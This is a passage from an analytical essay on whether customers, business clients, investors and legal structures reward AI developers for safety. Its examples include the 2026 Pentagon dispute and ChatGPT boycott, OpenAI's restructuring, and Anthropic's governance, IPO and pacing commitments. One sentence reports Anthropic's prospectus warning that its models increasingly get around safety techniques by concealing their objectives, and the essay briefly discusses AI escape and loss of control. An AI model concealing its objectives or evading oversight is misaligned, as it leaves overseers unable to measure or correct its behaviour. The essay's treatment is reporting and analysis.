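| No human review of chats | $11.20 | $134 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | $78 | 16% |
| No training on chats | $2.97 | $36 | 16% |

Price was the main reason in another 38% of choices.

All three features benefit the person who pays for them. Zou did not offer a plan that protected anyone else, so the experiment doesn't show what users would pay to prevent a catastrophe. The $2 billion safety programme needed $40 a year from each customer, slightly more than these users would pay to keep their own conversations out of a training set.

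Respondents would also pay more to avoid human review when they had more to lose. They would pay $15.24 a month for tasks they considered highly sensitive, compared with $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

The dollar figures are probably too high, because respondents didn't have to pay. Zou also left out the "neither" answers when estimating them, so the figures exclude anyone who disliked both plans at the prices offered. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

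Zou thinks people lack information more than they lack concern. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on their chats, and those who did know used more privacy tools. If most users don't know how their own chats are used, very few can know how much a developer spends on protecting the public. A seller they trusted could help inform them, provided they wanted that protection.

Zou also asked respondents to rank AI assistants by trust. Among those who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Google's Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it, a gap of 35 points. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. Zou concludes that smaller developers earn trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trust a developer may be more likely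 to sign up.

This kind of trust is a poor guide to catastrophic safety. Customers can learn from using a chatbot whether it answers well and follows instructions, but they learn almost nothing about how carefully the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Greater trust also didn't clearly bring in more money, since 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's.

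A small change to Zou's experiment would test the sceptical argument much more directly. Some plans could include a programme to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, at an extra $3 or so a month. Half the respondents could read that an ordinary company runs the programme, and the other half that a nonprofit controls the company. The premium people in the first group would pay would measure their concern for strangers, reduced by any doubts about the company. The difference between the two groups' premiums would measure the effect of nonprofit control.

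### What business clients look for

In July 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers who have a say in their companies' decisions. Its *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the results for three separate samples: 2,003 managers at businesses of any size, 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, and 500 at larger ones.

At the largest companies, 78% called the accuracy and quality of a model's output "very important" in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, then legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost came eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. Among the largest companies that had recently changed their AI setup, 49% named better quality as a major reason and 48% named security or data governance, but only 22% named lower cost.

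These answers are moderately encouraging for a developer that wants to charge more to pay for safety, because a small surcharge might not lose it many business clients. They are discouraging for one whose safety work makes its model slower or less capable. In the $2 billion example, a rival could use the money to cut its price or improve its model, and business clients appear to be more sensitive to improvements in the model.

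The top criteria mostly protect the buyer, since inaccurate answers and data leaks cost it money. Compliance is different, because laws often protect people outside the company. A bank that must not discriminate against loan applicants has a reason to pay for a model that treats them fairly. But it would be paying to avoid a penalty, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model, so it would pay only for as much fairness as the law requires.

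### The same people as citizens

Americans want much more caution when pollsters ask them about AI policy. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

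Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people, many of them in six mostly Republican states, and its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that most would penalise AI companies for harms.

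People haven't stopped buying or using AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably.

A purely self-interested person could hold both positions without hypocrisy. If a law spread the cost of the $2 billion safety programme over all 8 billion people, she would pay 25 cents a year for $1.25 of protection, so she should support it. But if her own developer asks her for $40 and nobody else has to pay, she should refuse, like the self-interested customer in the worked example. Strong support for regulation in polls is therefore compatible with weak demand for safer products.

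There are also reasons to discount the polls. Respondents give up nothing by supporting caution in a poll, and they might feel differently about a rule that doubled the price of their subscription. Those who said "too fast" may not have had catastrophe in mind. Respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, and a Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

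This support may also be hard to turn into law. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that President Trump has resisted one because of competition with China.

### A boycott over surveillance and weapons

In late February 2026, two frontier developers publicly made opposite choices, within days of each other, about a matter that affected outsiders. Customers could show what they thought by switching developers.

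Anthropic had become the first AI company cleared to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the order of events from a later court opinion:

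- In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. That label usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The work was worth up to $200 million.

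OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement contained the same core protections that Anthropic had asked for. But Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand, and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

Users quickly spread the phrase "Cancel ChatGPT" on social media, and some posted guides to moving accounts to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

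The increase in uninstalls was smaller than it sounds. Hypothetically, if one user in 2,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day, a 295% increase would mean about four in 2,000 did. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude was also rising in the App Store before the dispute. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and it stayed in the top ten afterwards. Sponsored answers annoy users themselves, and Zou's respondents said they would pay to avoid them. So some of the growth that people credit to Anthropic's stand over surveillance and weapons probably came from advertisements that appealed to users' own convenience.

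By June, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of the AI users Zou surveyed, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. About a third had used Claude at least once in the previous month. Without a similar survey from before the boycott, we can't tell how much Claude gained. But even if everyone who mainly used Claude had switched to it because of the Pentagon dispute, which is surely false, that would be only 7% of users.

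### What the boycott says about willingness to pay

The boycott is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical argument, in which customers ignore harm to outsiders, because some users did change their behaviour over how a company's product might affect other people. It is much weaker evidence of how much they would pay for safety.

Switching took the boycotters very little money or effort. Both assistants had free versions, and Claude had recently added a way to import the memory another assistant had built up about a user. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant at some point, so many people may already have had another app on their phones. In the worked example, a customer pays when a × q × $200 is at least her cost of $40. If her cost is close to zero, even a very small concern for strangers (a) is enough. A boycotter might still have refused to pay an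 extra $40 a year or to accept a noticeably weaker model.

The circumstances also made Anthropic unusually easy to believe (q). It had given up a contract and provoked the government, which a company that didn't mean what it said would have had less reason to do. The customers didn't need a legal form to reassure them, and it would not have helped them choose. Both companies are public benefit corporations, and only OpenAI, which the customers were leaving, is controlled by a nonprofit.

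Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also easier to picture than a loss of control. American users could imagine the government reading their own messages, so part of their concern was for themselves. They could also see whether a developer said yes or no to the Pentagon. If a developer cut its budget for testing dangerous capabilities, the cut might never make the news, and customers would have no specific event to react to.

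Party politics was also part of the reaction. Axios reports in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that some users cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". For some people, switching may have been mainly a way to oppose Trump. A dispute over biological weapons or loss of control might not divide people along party lines, and so might attract less support from either side.

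The boycott's most important effect may have been on OpenAI's contract. If Scientific American is right that public anger helped bring about the limits on surveillance, customers protected outsiders even though most of them soon went back to ChatGPT or never left. Kaufmann and colleagues allowed for this possibility, saying that buyers might matter more if their behaviour influences what a company does later. The customers' part is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's employees, who were also angry and were harder to replace.

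### The Pentagon as a customer

In this dispute, the government was the buyer, and it wanted fewer restrictions on use and punished the seller that kept them, even though a government has more to lose from a catastrophe than a household does.

The punishment went well beyond the loss of a sale. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, and the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ban also covers contractors' work for the department. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But the designation rested on two laws, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the part under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. In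 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon's argument has some force. Many people would say that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what an army may lawfully do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

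That fear is a form of contract failure. The Pentagon could not inspect a model closely enough to be sure that it would follow orders in a crisis, so it had to decide whether to trust the company that made it. A family trusts a nonprofit nursing home partly because the home's purpose is to look after residents, which is what the family wants. But a buyer that disagrees with the seller's purpose has reason to prefer a seller that wants only to be paid. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that governments will turn to nonprofits when they can't monitor a contract, but that seems to depend on the two sides wanting the same thing.

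It is less clear whether the Pentagon objected to the restrictions themselves. Axios reports that the Pentagon agreed to similar red lines when it signed with OpenAI. It may have objected mainly to Anthropic insisting on enforcing the limits itself, or arguing with the Pentagon in public. The California judge's finding of retaliation fits that reading. Either way, other developers could see that Anthropic was severely penalized for refusing a large customer on behalf of outsiders, and that a competitor was ready to take the contract within hours of Anthropic losing it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

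So far the penalty has not visibly held Anthropic back. Its revenue was $11.56 billion from April to June, more than double the previous quarter's, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. The whole Pentagon contract was worth less than 2% of that quarter's revenue. A company that depended on military work could not have afforded the same refusal. Anthropic's revenue might also have grown faster without the dispute. In the prospectus, the company warns of customers delaying purchases, forgoing them or asking for extra contractual protection because of it, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

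### Safety or reliability

The customers who reward Anthropic's caution may be businesses rather than boycotters. A December 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on large language models at 40%, up from 12% two years earlier, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. VentureBeat, citing the report, attributes the reversal to Anthropic's "safety-first development", which it believes produced models that behave more predictably.

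The market shares need some care, because Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. Morning Consult found in July 2026 that Claude was in use or approved for use at only 20% of the largest companies, behind Microsoft's Copilot (73%), Gemini (47%) and ChatGPT Enterprise (44%). Both findings can be true, since a few clients with many programmers can spend a great deal. Together they suggest that Anthropic's lead in spending comes more from heavy use by some businesses than from a general preference for the safest supplier.

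VentureBeat's own examples are mostly about benefits to the client. A director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said that Anthropic put more weight on safety and security than other suppliers did, and discussed security at every meeting. GitLab, which makes software that programmers use to manage their code, praised Claude for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". An executive at a health marketing company liked that Claude's writing had suffered less as the model became more intelligent. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic's published safety report on one model was 153 pages long, compared with 60 for OpenAI's, and says a longer report helps a client's purchasing staff. These are good reasons for a business to choose a supplier, but none involves paying to protect people outside it.

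There are other explanations for Anthropic's success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Its models are also popular for programming. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, nearly five times its share of users overall. If programmers choose Claude because it writes better code, Anthropic's reputation for safety may add little to its success.

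The best argument for VentureBeat's view is that some of the same work improves reliability and protects against loss of control. According to the article, Anthropic monitors around 10 million features inside its models during testing, including some that correspond to concepts such as deception and bias, and the tools that catch safety problems also catch inconsistent behaviour. In the earlier example, this kind of overlap persuaded the customer with a = 0.1.

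The overlap between reliability and safety stops helping if a competitor can supply reliability alone for less. VentureBeat expects prices to shift once freely available models become reliable enough for everyday business use. Morning Consult found that 36% of the largest companies thought they might replace a main AI platform within a year, so a developer could not count on customer loyalty.

A better test of whether businesses value protecting outsiders would be a safeguard that does nothing for the client, or makes the product slightly worse, such as a filter that sometimes blocks legitimate biology research. None of VentureBeat's examples involves such a safeguard. If businesses stayed with a developer that used stricter filters than rivals offering the same price and quality, that would be some evidence that they value protecting outsiders. Staying even when the filters interfered with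 their work would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic does not seem to be counting on customers to pay it for slowing down. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists its safety stance as a possible source of political trouble. This is weak evidence, because a prospectus is supposed to list anything that might go wrong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it understates how much the company would give up for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will limit the speed of its research only if the rest of the industry does the same.

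## How OpenAI and Anthropic financed a safety mission

Investors have supplied almost all the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised, but both companies wrote a mission into their legal structure before they had much to sell. Their histories offer some evidence on whether such a structure attracts money or customers, and whether it restrains a company after it has raised the money.

### OpenAI's move from donations to ordinary shares

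OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and said it could do research without having to earn a financial return. Most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI's own account of its structure puts total donations at about $130 million, and roughly a third of that came from Musk.

OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019, saying that donations could not keep up with the cost of computing power and staff and that it would need billions of dollars. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. Four months later Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, nearly eight times what donors gave in total.

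OpenAI's cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and until then an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to them as to any other company's shareholder. So the 2019 deal is poor evidence that investors like payout limits, because OpenAI had nearly removed the nondistribution constraint before it got the money.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave. Their threat was strong largely because of money. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and staff were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not replace the staff or the computers.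 They had not accused Altman of releasing anything dangerous, so the episode did not show whether a nonprofit board could stop a risky model.

A year later, the caps on investors' payouts had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors, at this scale of capital, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The Japanese group SoftBank, which agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, said the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This condition is fairly direct evidence that investors objected to the caps, since up to half of the money depended on the restructuring.

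OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a say because the assets belonged to a charity. The recapitalisation in October 2025 removed the caps but left the nonprofit in control, with a stake worth about a thousand times what donors had given. The Foundation has since said it will spend $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI. Charity law seems to have restrained OpenAI more than sceptics of state oversight would have predicted, probably because the sums were enormous and the publicity intense.

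It is unclear whether the nonprofit got a good price. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything:

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

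The $1 trillion is an assumption, and the Foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises very steeply. But OpenAI's founders designed the caps for a world in which AI transforms the economy, and the old claim would have been worth much more in that world.

### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded the rival developer xAI, and sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Ellman doubted that donors could make a nonprofit's managers use gifts as the donors intended, and Musk failed to do so despite being a very large donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers. But he also runs a competitor, so his defeat is weaker evidence of how a disinterested donor would have fared.

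Former directors' testimony that Altman had misled them may be more useful than the verdict. If it is true, the nonprofit's board was like the nursing-home family, unable to check what the person in charge told it. Hwang and Lund's view that the board dismissed Altman in 2023 out of wounded pride would then seem less convincing, though the former directors have an obvious reason to defend their decision.

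According to Fortune, only three companies have ever put guardians of a mission above investors inside a for-profit structure. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board spent years in open conflict with its owner, Unilever. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who co-wrote a paper about the three with Idan Reiter, argues that OpenAI's restructuring does not solve the underlying problem.

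### What Anthropic's investors agreed to

Anthropic never had to escape a payout limit, because it has sold shares to investors since its early days. Its growth has been extraordinary. The table combines revenue figures from Huxiu and Mowshowitz with the price investors put on the company at about the same time:

| Period | Revenue in the period | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | About $4 billion |
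| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $380 billion (February) |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $965 billion (May) |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | $1.5 trillion (November) |

The last valuation comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), which covers the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from that sale. Another $26.0 billion came from seven companies that make chips or run data centres, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The combined sum of about $117.6 billion is roughly 900 times the total donors gave OpenAI.

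These investors accepted little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a form companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The chip and data-centre companies received non-voting shares.

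The safest conclusion is that an unusual structure did not deter investors from a company growing this fast. This does not show that the mission attracted the money, or that investors will pay for a company whose controllers answer to something other than profit, because there are simpler explanations. Investors in Meta also accept that its founder controls the votes. Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Huxiu lists computing agreements of about $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, so those two had a commercial reason to keep their customer well funded. Anthropic's investors also seem to have minded giving up votes far less than OpenAI's investors minded a limit on payouts.

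### How far the structure binds the people in charge

Anthropic's trustees hold special shares that carry no claim on profits, so the company's structure keeps profits from the trustees much as the nondistribution constraint would. The founders' controlling share carries no claim on profits either, but the founders also own ordinary shares that do.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder who honors the pledge would keep only a fifth of any money made by cutting corners, while the owner of the nursing home could keep all of it. The pledge therefore reduces the financial incentive to cut corners, but a founder who owned 1% of a $1.5 trillion company would still have $3 billion. It also does not reduce the satisfaction of running the leading AI developer.

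Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the IPO price, that stock would be worth about $75 billion, several hundred times what donors gave OpenAI. Commercial success could therefore pay for a great deal of work that customers would never buy. But the fund's budget, like the OpenAI Foundation's, would depend on its company's share price.

Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, including non-customers. But the directors can decide how much weight to give these outsiders, and experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

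Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the arrangement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that a shareholder or group can enforce the trust agreement only with at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares, held for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. Even with some shares excluded from the pool, that holding would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but it gives none to the victims of a catastrophe.

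Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint depends mostly on what its seven founders want. They left OpenAI over safety, which is some reassurance about them.

### Catastrophe as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan, and said that this worry exists inside the company too. It also told them that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are well behaved. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

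Mowshowitz finds the same document too mild because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of AI to do what people intend as ordinary technical problems. Both readings can be right, since the warnings are startling for a prospectus but brief for a 10% chance of human extinction.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its duties to the public may reduce the value of its shares. A prospectus has to list such risks, but Anthropic would have had less reason to describe safety as a cost if it expected customers to reward it for protecting outsiders.

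Mowshowitz reads the business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models in a cycle that speeds up. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan therefore depends on the kind of progress that people worried about loss of control fear most.

Sharma suggests boards should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion. Spread evenly over nine years, that would be $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion in 90 days. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, which raised another $117.6 billion, so the company could easily pay for a 90-day delay.

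A long pause would be harder for Anthropic to afford. Its third-quarter revenue came to about $67 billion at a yearly rate, less than its commitments to buy computing power would require. Only further growth can pay for those commitments, so they limit the company's freedom to slow down, whatever its trustees believe.

### Acting while rivals continue

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company replaced it with safety goals that it calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases.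 It now describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a company that paused alone would let others take the lead in AI development.

The two-developer game suggests that "they would do it anyway" is a bad excuse if each developer's speed adds its own harm, and a much better one if a single reckless developer is enough to cause most of the damage. For the escape of an uncontrollable AI, one reckless developer may well be enough, though another would add to the chance of disaster. For misuse, the strength of the excuse depends on whether the rival's model can give an attacker the same help.

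Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. Sharma reports that the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose the risk. The extra approval is sensible because that argument is so convenient for a company that wants to release a model. But the requirement is weaker than the old promise, since the company can go ahead once it has approval.

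Amodei has since called for a slower pace across the industry in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws to require it. Anthropic took some steps at once, including a commitment that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. This goes slightly further than Mowshowitz predicted in October, when he expected Anthropic to limit its pace only if the whole industry did.

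Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest measure. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, drawing on Reuters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and older models would continue the research during each one. Anthropic can also sell the new model during the wait, so the rule slows its research without losing it customers.

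A second step, which looks more expensive, was to put off the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In its prospectus, the company says that a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, was meant to strengthen its defences against model theft. Theft would endanger the public, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards. But Anthropic would also lose its most valuable asset, and an ordinary company might well have accepted the delay for that reason alone.

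Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors clearly weren't alarmed. They may have expected the steps to cost little, or hoped for laws that would also slow down rivals, but we can't tell which from a few hours of trading in a volatile new share.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was much better than earlier models at hacking into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. Other customers kept buying older Claude models. This is a better test than the delay in training, because honest customers would have benefited from the stronger model, while hackers using it would mostly have harmed other people.

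The danger was partly real. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

General customers waited about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The company thus sold most of the capability to everyone and withheld the part it considered most dangerous. If the safeguards work well, this is close to what a careful developer ought to do, because defenders had a head start and the filters reduced the danger afterwards.

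The restriction also did Anthropic no visible commercial harm. Its revenue more than doubled in a quarter when its best model was off the market most of the time. On 28 May it announced that it had raised $65 billion, and Fortune reports that it filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June. Eight days later it put Fable 5 on sale. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as presenting its products as so good that they're bad. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising. A company short of computing power would also have a commercial reason to ration an expensive new model.

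The caution may still have been sincere. But the episode is a weak test, mainly because Anthropic was ahead. If a model is about seven months ahead of the trend, customers who want something equally strong have nowhere else to go, so its developer loses little business by waiting two months. In the game, a careful developer loses business to its rival. We can't tell from Mythos Preview what Anthropic would have done if a competitor had been selling an equally capable model without restrictions.

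### Drift towards profit, or a race to the top

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for a process that pulls companies away from their social aims even when most shareholders share those aims. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 while it keeps to its mission, and a bidder who would drop the mission offers $120. A shareholder with one vote in a million may want the mission to survive, but refusing the offer would cost her $20 a share and almost certainly not change the outcome. If most shareholders think this way, the bidder gets the company and drops the mission. The self-interested AI customer refused to pay $40 for much the same reason.

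Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point to ABC News about Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Twitter's directors could not have turned down so high an offer merely because they distrusted Musk with a public forum, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and questions whether their unusual structures can restrain it. Events since then fit the thesis fairly well. OpenAI went from paying investors nothing to capped payouts to ordinary shares, each time because it needed more money. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it promised to pause, and it withdrew the promise in the month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation.

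A hostile takeover can't explain what happened at Anthropic, however, because the founders and the Trust can together block one, and the company had no public shareholders when it changed its policy. If there was drift, it came from the managers. They may have come to want computing power and a leading position for the sake of the mission, and a rule about payouts doesn't weaken that motive.

Amodei, by contrast, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is one public example. He also says that careful behaviour spreads between companies through a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this sometimes happens with customers too. His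 emphasis on recruits fits the evidence that staff are more likely than customers to pay for safety.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the White House accord of September 2026 then encouraged similar steps across the industry. If rivals carry them out, non-customers everywhere benefit from a choice that one company made first. But the accord was a government initiative, so recruits and customers may have had little to do with it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,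 2026).

The theory also resembles the "saviour premium" from the race models, because both give a company that thinks it is the safest a reason to stay in front. Amodei acknowledges a tension in his race to the top, which works best for the leading company even though a leader speeds up the whole field.

Customers' behaviour suggests that they bought Anthropic's models for their capability. Anthropic charged for about 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, according to Huxiu, so its income depends on how much clients use its models. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which would still be high for almost any other company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models, which had slipped compared with OpenAI's, and also mentions seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how Anthropic keeps their data. Safety may have kept some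 clients loyal, but Anthropic's mission did not change that quarter, so the slowdown seems to have come from changes in the product.

### Why two companies cannot settle it

Anthropic's revenue doesn't show whether its safety mission contributed to its growth. The mission may have attracted the staff who built good models, or the models may have been good for some other reason, and Anthropic would have grown in either case.

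Comparisons with other developers are of limited use because there are only a handful and they differ in many ways. Google and Meta remained under ordinary shareholder control and kept competing. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation, quietly gave up that status in 2024, as CNBC later reported, and went on raising billions. These cases suggest that developers don't need a mission-protecting legal form to raise money. They don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have done worse without one, and they leave out any mission-driven developers that ran out of money early.

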